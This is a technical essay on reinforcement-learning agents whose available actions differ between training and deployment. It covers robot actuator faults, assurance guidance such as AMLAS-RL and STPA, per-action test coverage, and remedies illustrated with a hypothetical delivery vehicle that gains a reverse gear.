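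When an actuator fails, the list of available commands often stays the same. The policy can still send a command to a failed motor, but the motor won't turn. The agent therefore has to infer from the robot's behaviour which actions still have their usual effect.

Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, give each joint of a simulated robot a health value h between 0 and 1. The simulator multiplies the joint's command by h, so a command of 10 has the effect of 6 when h is 0.6. A network called HealthNet, trained to match the simulator's true health values, estimates the health of every joint from the ten most recent pairs of observation and command. The policy receives these estimates as an extra input. They serve much the same purpose as A in π(a|s,A), except that an action can be partly available.

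The researchers compared this policy with one trained on healthy robots and another trained on robots with damaged joints but given no health estimates. Cassie is a two-legged robot and Go2 has four legs. The first three rows give average total rewards, which are comparable only within a row. The last two rows give success rates for a robot arm.

| Task, with damaged joints | Trained on healthy robots | Trained with damage | Trained with damage and health estimates |
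|---|---|---|---|
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.89 | 16.86 | 52.14 |
| Cassie, rough ground | 16.94 | 20.57 | 38.29 |
| Go2, flat ground | 12.37 | 18.22 | 36.07 |
| Stacking a cube | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Opening a cabinet drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

On its own, practice with damage raised Cassie's reward on flat ground by only 13%, probably because a policy that can't tell which joint is weak has to find a single way of walking that works for every kind of damage. The results are averages over three training runs and many combinations of damage, with up to eight of the 12 joints affected on the walking robots.

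All of these tests took place in simulation. For Cassie and Go2, a command is a target position measured from a default pose, and the health value scales the distance from that pose. At zero health, the motor would still hold the joint in its default position, whereas a real motor without power lets the joint swing freely. A policy that coped with the simulated fault might therefore not cope with the real one.

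Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) model lost power more directly in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, by reducing the motor's turning force. They trained a controller for a 68 kg four-legged robot whose joints could fail in mid-walk. Each joint's faults began with 25% of normal force remaining. Whenever the robot still walked well enough, the program removed another 1.25 percentage points, reaching complete loss after 20 successes. The controller infers the fault from its three latest sets of readings, which span 0.04 seconds. Most of the benefit of using several sets came from adding the second, since one set can't show how a joint is responding over time.

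For each trained controller, the researchers tested 1,024 simulated robots on stepped terrain. Each robot lost one random joint after five seconds and then had to keep going for another 20. Knee failures were generally the hardest to handle and often led the robot to walk on three legs. When a hip joint failed, that leg could still help with balance. The controller also handled a knee failure on the real robot, but only on flat ground, because the robot had no system for measuring the terrain.

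With a modular design, no single policy has to handle every fault. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026), a fault detector activates a specialist policy for each type of actuator failure. A wrong diagnosis could activate the wrong specialist. *FT-WBC* (2026) points out that earlier work on legged robots covers only predefined faults and only walking. A robot with an arm must also keep the arm steady and within reach of its work when a leg fails.

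### Learning from recent experience

HealthNet adjusts to changes in known actions. *In-context reinforcement learning* is more general. A trained network takes a record of recent actions and their results as input and adapts its behaviour without changing its parameters. A language model does something similar when it uses a new tool after seeing a few examples.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2023) presents Headless-AD, a model that handles new actions by inferring what each one does from examples in its record of past interactions. In small test environments, it maintained its performance on new and larger action sets.

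More recent work has attempted a wider range of tasks. *Vintix* (2025) reports that its model could not handle substantially new tasks. Two of its better results were 47% of expert performance at unlocking a door and 31% at opening one inwards. *Vintix II* (2026) reports substantially better results on unseen tasks than earlier models of this kind. Both projects tested new tasks rather than new actions as such, so they are only indirect evidence that a model could learn to use a newly connected gear.

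In-context learning also requires a chance to experiment. *Learning-Guided Sparsification of Dynamic Graphs in Robotic Exploration* (2026) describes an initial plan to use it for an exploring robot whose available actions kept changing. The plan was dropped because every action immediately changed the next set of actions, which left the model no time to learn what each one did.

### Meeting a safety requirement

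A safety requirement usually limits how often a system may cause harm, including harm from newly available actions. The methods above were mostly built to raise average performance, and they rely heavily on new actions being similar to known ones.

If the delivery vehicle gains a forward speed between two that it used in training, the policy has a reasonable basis for scoring the new speed. It lacks that basis for "reverse", which is outside the training range, like the untried negative wheel speeds discussed earlier.

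More observations of reversing may not solve this. A hundred recordings from an empty yard would show that the vehicle moves backwards, but not that a cyclist is often behind it. The policy could still avoid the cyclist if training had taught it to check for people in whatever direction it was about to move. But if the vehicle had only driven forwards in training, the policy could have done just as well there by checking only the front.

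Average reward can also favour the more dangerous of two policies. Suppose one policy earns 10 on every trip, while another earns 10.5 on 999 trips out of 1,000 and causes an accident worth −100 on the remaining one. The second policy has the higher average, about 10.39. The averages that Zhang and colleagues report have the same weakness. Cassie's large increase, from 14.89 to 52.14, could come from fewer falls, better walking between falls, or both. Gravina and colleagues come closer to measuring safety by recording how long each robot survives after a fault. But even if a controller had completed all 1,024 trials without a fall, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it falls in fewer than about one in 340 similar faults.

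The need to try an action is harder to remove. A website that recommends the wrong tutorial after an update wastes a few minutes of a user's time, but if the delivery vehicle goes through the same early drop in performance with "reverse", it may hurt someone. Developers can reduce the danger by trying the action themselves under controlled conditions, as Jain and colleagues did with their test ball, and giving the agent the recordings. The vehicle's recordings would have to include reversing both in an empty yard and with dummies behind it.

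Estimating faults from recent movement works for a robot's legs, which are in constant use, and seems safer than running special experiments. But an emergency brake may go unused for weeks, so a vehicle's recent record would not show that the brake had failed until the vehicle needed to stop. A short brake test before the vehicle leaves the depot would reveal a failure at little risk.

With a policy that takes A as an input, developers can also keep "reverse" out of A until they have tested it. If training used varied sets, the vehicle has already practised driving without some of its actions, so the delay should reduce its performance only slightly. But developers can't choose when a motor burns out, so the vehicle has to practise losing its actions before it goes on the road.

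## How to specify, measure and argue that the actions match

A policy that takes the list of available actions as an input still depends on that list being correct and on training having covered the actions in it. Developers of safety-critical systems often have to defend claims that these conditions hold in an *assurance case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Guidance on assurance cases for learning systems tends to cover actions only briefly, so developers have to adapt advice meant for other purposes to check action sets.

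### Where current guidance puts the actions

The 2022 guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club covers the two parts of the matching requirement under separate objectives. Objective COM1-3 covers whether actions have the same effects in training as in use. Under it, developers show that the training data capture the behaviour they want. For a reinforcement learner, this means checking how the training environment responds to the agent's actions, because an inaccurate simulator can teach the wrong behaviour. Which actions are available is covered under COM3-1, where developers justify their choice of algorithm.

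It makes sense to consider actions there during design, but later changes are easy to miss. The delivery vehicle's developers would justify the actions "continue" and "brake hard" when they chose the learning algorithm. If another team connected the gearbox months later, nobody would have an obvious reason to reopen COM3-1.

COM1-4, the objective on distribution shift, seems to fit such changes better. For reinforcement learning, however, the Club names only two sources of shift there, a changed environment and a changed reward function. Its suggestion to compare the table of rewards in operation with the table from training might still reveal a new action. Each table has an entry for every pair of state and action, so a newly connected reverse gear could show up as extra entries. But a vehicle that steers by camera images has far too many states for a table.

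Under COM2-5, the Club also gives a simple measure of test coverage, which is the number of state–action pairs the agent has attempted. It presents all these objectives as provisional and not yet proven through use.

SASWG's *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems V4* (2024) is the fourth edition of the guidance. Its abstract repeats the aims of the 2022 edition almost word for word and mentions no change in how the guidance treats actions. Developers should still check the objectives against V4 before citing them, particularly because the Safety Critical Systems Club's web page *Safety of AI / Autonomous Systems Working Group* still presented version 3 as the group's guidance in 2026.

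*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) presents SAFE-RL, a framework with three goals, ten subgoals and 17 questions. Developers must support each answer with evidence. The framework uses questions rather than claims because a conventional safety case can reinforce the existing beliefs of the people who write it. None of the subgoals mentions the set of available actions. The closest ones concern automatic overrides and whether a person can take control of the agent, and a vehicle could satisfy both but still have no way to call for help itself.

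One of the framework's questions is whether the system can detect unfamiliar states. An expert who tried the framework on drones answered that his system would measure how far incoming observations lie from the training data. This is a good answer, but like other monitors of sensor readings, the method would not detect a newly connected gear.

In aviation, official guidance on reinforcement learning is still in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) has proposed a third issue of its concept paper on AI, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, and took comments on it until 12 August. The draft also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, where a hand-over action is both more important and harder to provide. EASA did not mention any specific requirement on actions in its announcement. Its rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*,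 builds on the second issue, which predates the extension to reinforcement learning, so binding rules on a reinforcement learner's actions are probably some way off.

### Four data properties, applied to actions

Imrie and colleagues offer a more detailed method, AMLAS-RL. It adapts an earlier method for systems that learn from fixed sets of examples, and has six stages:

1. *Scoping.* Developers describe the system and its surroundings, and decide which safety requirements the learning component must meet.
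2. *Safety requirements.* They translate these into a form that the engineers who build the agent can use.
3. *Data management.* They write a training plan and an internal test plan, while an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see.
4. *Model learning.* They design the reward, train one or more agents and test them.
5. *Model verification.* The independent team carries out its plan.
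6. *Model deployment.* Engineers test the agent inside the complete system and log its errors.

If any stage fails, the team may have to return to an earlier one. Each stage also produces part of the assurance case, so the team builds the argument as it develops the system.

The third stage matters most for action sets. In supervised learning, developers check whether their data are relevant, accurate, complete and balanced. A reinforcement learner generates its own data, so Imrie and colleagues apply these four properties to the simulator and the training plan. They say that state-action pairs should be a primary concern, but their examples are mostly about states and dynamics. The last column of the table, which is not part of AMLAS-RL, extends the properties to action sets.

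| Property | AMLAS-RL, for a simulator | Extension to actions |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | simulated inputs mirror those of the deployed system | training offers the commands that the deployed system accepts |
| Accuracy | the simulator reproduces real dynamics | each command has its real effect, including delays and failures |
| Completeness | the simulator covers the operating environment | each action occurs in every kind of state where the deployed agent can take it |
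| Balance | training encourages exploration and revisits states | actions that the agent seldom prefers still occur often enough to estimate their value |

Completeness is the property developers are most likely to misjudge. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, in *Sufficiency of training data*, give the example of animal pictures in which the type of animal is inappropriately correlated with the background. The pictures include every animal but lack some combinations of animal and background. The vehicle that could reverse only inside its depot has the same gap, because reversing is never combined with any other location.

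### What the vehicle trials verified

Imrie and colleagues took their two-wheeled vehicle through the first five stages. The vehicle had to meet the limits described earlier on success and on time in unsafe zones, and it could hit the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. The last row comes from a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's journeys, with probabilities estimated from 5,000 trials.

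| Test | Reached the goal (at least 60%) | Average steps in unsafe zones (at most 20) | Hit the obstacle (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| developers' 1,000 trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| simplified model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The team planned the targeted trials before it saw the trained agent, and those trials exposed a weakness that every other test had missed. The success rates are weaker evidence than they look, though. With 304 successes in 500 random trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56.5% to 65%, and 57.6% in 250 trials is compatible with a true rate of 60%. The longer time in unsafe zones is a clearer sign of a problem, although the paper doesn't report how much that time varied between missions.

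The results also contain little information about actions, because the training records covered rewards, time to the goal, collisions and time in unsafe zones, but not the wheel speeds used. A vehicle that never reversed could have produced every row of the table. The simplified model has the same limitation because it describes the vehicle's position only by its distance from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. An obstacle 0.2 metres ahead and one 0.2 metres behind are therefore the same state, although reversing would avoid the first and hit the second.

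Imrie and colleagues introduce a shield only at the sixth stage of the method. They suggest that if the complete system fails at that stage, the team might trace the fault in the error log and add a post-shield. Adding it would change the effects of the commands that the independent team had already verified.

If the shield stops the vehicle whenever it is about to come too close to the obstacle, the vehicle could run out of energy, because it uses energy at the same rate whatever it does. If it stops inside an unsafe zone, the time it spends there also keeps growing. The success rate would drop below 60% if just five of the 304 successful missions failed in these ways. The shield might also turn some of the 27 collisions into successes. We cannot tell from the earlier trials which effect is larger, because the vehicle had no shield in them.

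Under AMLAS-RL, a team that returns to the fourth stage can repeat verification with new trials. But engineers may treat the shield as a small addition during integration and keep the old results. It would be simpler to include any planned shield in the system description from the start and to verify the agent both with and without it, because some agents come to depend on their shields.

### Listing and comparing the actions

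Developers can combine these ideas into a single check, although no published standard prescribes the combination. The check starts with a list of everything the deployed system can do. Engineers should compile this list from the system's wiring, permissions and network connections rather than from the policy's list of outputs, which contains only what its designers had in mind.

The list should include hand-over actions and anything else that can alter the effect of a command. The Safety Critical Systems Club describes a design in which a switch chooses between the learning component and a simpler, traditionally written program. Whenever the switch selects the simpler program, the agent's commands have no effect. The list should also include faults, because a failed motor changes what the agent can do.

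The action "stop" needs particular care because, as the Club points out, a stopped car may be safe in one place but in danger on a level crossing or in a motorway lane. Developers who list "stop" once, as a safe action everywhere, will overlook this difference.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) can help to find omissions. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the control actions that could cause them. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to learned policies. Its types of unsafe action include "missing actions", where an agent fails to respond to a critical situation, whether or not it had the means. The term therefore covers failures that need different repairs. If a delivery vehicle doesn't call the operator, the command may not exist, the radio link may be down, or the policy may never have learned to use the command.

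Analysts using STPA can find actions only in the settings they consider. In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), three analysts applied it over about six months to reinforcement learning for insulin injection. They left out operational settings because the technology was still at the research stage. At that stage, analysts can list the doses an agent might choose but can't yet determine what a patient or nurse will be able to do to the pump.

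The next step is to compare the list with the training interface, state by state. There are too many possible sensor readings to check each one, so developers need to group similar states. Senczyszyn and colleagues divide a drone's delivery mission into three parts: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing. They identified these parts from successful missions, and an aborted flight might not fit any of them, so a team checking action sets should add groups for missions that go wrong.

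For each group, engineers can send the same command to the simulator and to the real machine, and compare what happens. The delivery vehicle's results might look like this:

| Deployed action or event | In training | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| continue | same command and effect | none found |
| brake hard | dry roads only | different effect on wet roads |
| reverse | depot only | missing on streets |
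| call an operator | simulator accepts it but does nothing | missing everywhere |
| operator takes control | never happens | agent's commands temporarily have no effect |
| one motor fails | never happens | some movements become impossible |

Comparing command names would not have revealed the problems in the first four rows. It also helps if the development and verification teams compile their lists separately, because any difference shows that one team has forgotten something or misunderstood the system.

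### Coverage per action

Developers then need to know how thoroughly the agent tried each action in training and testing. Suppose a system has 1,000 states and five actions, all available in every state, which makes 5,000 state-action pairs. If the agent tries four of the actions in every state and never tries the fifth, it has covered 4,000 pairs, or 80% of the total, but none of the 1,000 pairs that involve the fifth action.

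| What the agent tried | What developers counted | Overall coverage | Lowest coverage of any counted action |
|---|---|---|---|
| four actions in all 1,000 states | all five actions | 80% | 0% |
| five actions, each in 800 states | all five actions | 80% | 80% |
| four actions in all 1,000 states | only the four in the simulator | 100% | 100% |

The first two agents have the same overall score, although one has wide experience of every action and the other has none of the fifth. The third row describes the first agent again, except that its developers took their list of actions from the simulator. A coverage figure therefore means little unless developers take the total from the deployed system and report the figure for each action as well as the average.

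Developers also need to count the actions the system executed, because a post-shield can replace the actions the agent chose. For continuous commands, such as two wheel speeds, they first have to divide each range into bands. Five bands for each wheel give 25 combinations, and coverage depends partly on where the boundaries lie. A boundary at zero matters more than the others because it separates forward from reverse.

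Trying an action once in a state counts as coverage, but developers may learn very little from it. If a cyclist is behind the vehicle in 1% of cases, one attempt at reversing will miss the danger 99% of the time. About 300 attempts give a 95% chance of meeting a cyclist. For one action in 1,000 states, that means 300,000 attempts, which is practical in a fast simulator but hardly practical with a real vehicle in a yard. Developers with a limited budget should concentrate on states where the action could prevent or cause serious harm, and record which states they left out.

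### Testing each mismatch

If an action was missing from training, testers should let the current policy use it in a simulator with realistic effects or on a closed site. The tests should include situations where the new action is right and others where it looks attractive but is wrong. If an action may become unavailable, testers should run complete missions without it, since the agent may make the harmful decision long before it needs the action. Removing actions one at a time won't find every problem, because several could fail together. Ten actions make 45 pairs, so testers may have to select the combinations that share a cable or a power supply.

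Changes in what an action does are easier to test systematically. Senczyszyn and colleagues test a grid of faults, delaying a drone's response by up to five time steps and adding random noise to its actuators. Six delays and six noise levels would make 36 combinations, so they concentrate their sampling on critical regions to limit the amount of testing. Both faults alter what a command does, so a team checking action sets would have to add cases in which a command does nothing.

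These tests can support a claim such as "In every state the vehicle can reach in use, it has the actions it trained with, and any differences in their effects are too small to change which actions are safe." The claim needs separate evidence that the list of actions is complete, that availability matches, that the effects are close enough, and that each action has adequate coverage. Good evidence on three of these can't make up for a gap in the fourth. Following Dearstyne and colleagues, a reviewer could ask which commands the deployed vehicle can execute that its simulator could not, because that question is harder to answer hastily than whether the action sets match.

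### Reassessing after a change

The evidence that the actions match goes out of date when somebody connects a gear, grants a permission or changes a shield's threshold. The Safety Critical Systems Club recommends that developers test each update before release on a fixed set of situations, with a minimum level of performance in each. It adds that the set may need to change with the system. This applies especially to new actions, because situations chosen when the vehicle couldn't reverse are unlikely to include a cyclist close behind it.

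The Club also discusses variants of a system for different places. If one country bans delivery vehicles from reversing on public roads, the local variant will have fewer actions. Some of the original test results will carry over, but the Club warns that confidence from earlier tests declines as the number of variants grows. Results from missions in which the original vehicle relied on reversing should not carry over.

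Software could catch some changes by comparing the available commands with the approved list each time the vehicle starts, and disabling any that are not on it. The Club suggests that a system whose update fails should usually return to its last working configuration. Suppose engineers install a policy trained to reverse and connect the gear, but the new policy doesn't load properly. If the software restores the old policy but leaves the gear connected, it recreates the original mismatch. The policy and the approved list of actions should therefore be updated together and restored together.

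### Widening training or narrowing deployment

When developers find an action that the deployed system can take but that was missing from training, they can either add it to training or remove it from the deployed system. Senczyszyn and colleagues similarly recommend responding to the hazards they find by changing the reward or the training scenarios, or by restricting the system to conditions in which tests have shown it to be safe.

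Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* that their drone succeeded in 55% of tests in heavy wind, and in 95% after they added wind to its training. The figures come from presentation slides with few details. They suggest that training can close a gap that testers have identified between training and deployment. However, the wind changed only the drone's surroundings, not its commands, and learning a new action may be harder than learning to use a familiar one in wind.

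Widening training keeps the benefit of the new action and gives the agent experience of what happens when the action is a bad idea. Of the two remedies, only widening training helps with actions the system may lose, because restricting the policy cannot restore a failed motor. However, retraining can change how the agent uses its old actions, so developers have to verify the whole policy again. They also need a training environment in which the new action has realistic effects.

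Narrowing deployment is quick and leaves the tested policy unchanged. It works best when engineers physically disconnect the action or remove the permission it needs. If they only mask it in software, safety depends on the mask. Narrowing suits actions that add convenience but can do serious harm, such as a payment tool for an assistant that only has to look up balances. It is a poor choice for an action that may be the only way to avoid an accident.

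A rough calculation can show which remedy is safer. Suppose a fleet of delivery vehicles has ten encounters a year in which only reversing would prevent an accident. Suppose also that vehicles retrained with reverse would use it 2,000 times a year, prevent all ten accidents, and cause a new one with probability p each time they reverse. Widening the training actions to include reverse then leads to 2,000p accidents a year, compared with ten without reverse, so it is safer only if p is below 0.5%.

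Developers need about 600 representative reversing trials without an accident to show with 95% confidence that p is below 0.5%. After 100 such trials, they could say only that p is below about 3%, which would allow nearly 60 accidents a year. Until they have about 600, they should keep the gear disconnected while they train and test.

Hand-over actions, such as calling an operator, need different treatment. Removing the call because the agent never used it in training would restore the match, but would also leave the vehicle unable to get help. If developers can't yet train the agent to call, they can use a separate rule, such as calling whenever the vehicle has stood still for two minutes. They still have to train the agent on what happens after a call, because its commands have different effects once an operator takes control.
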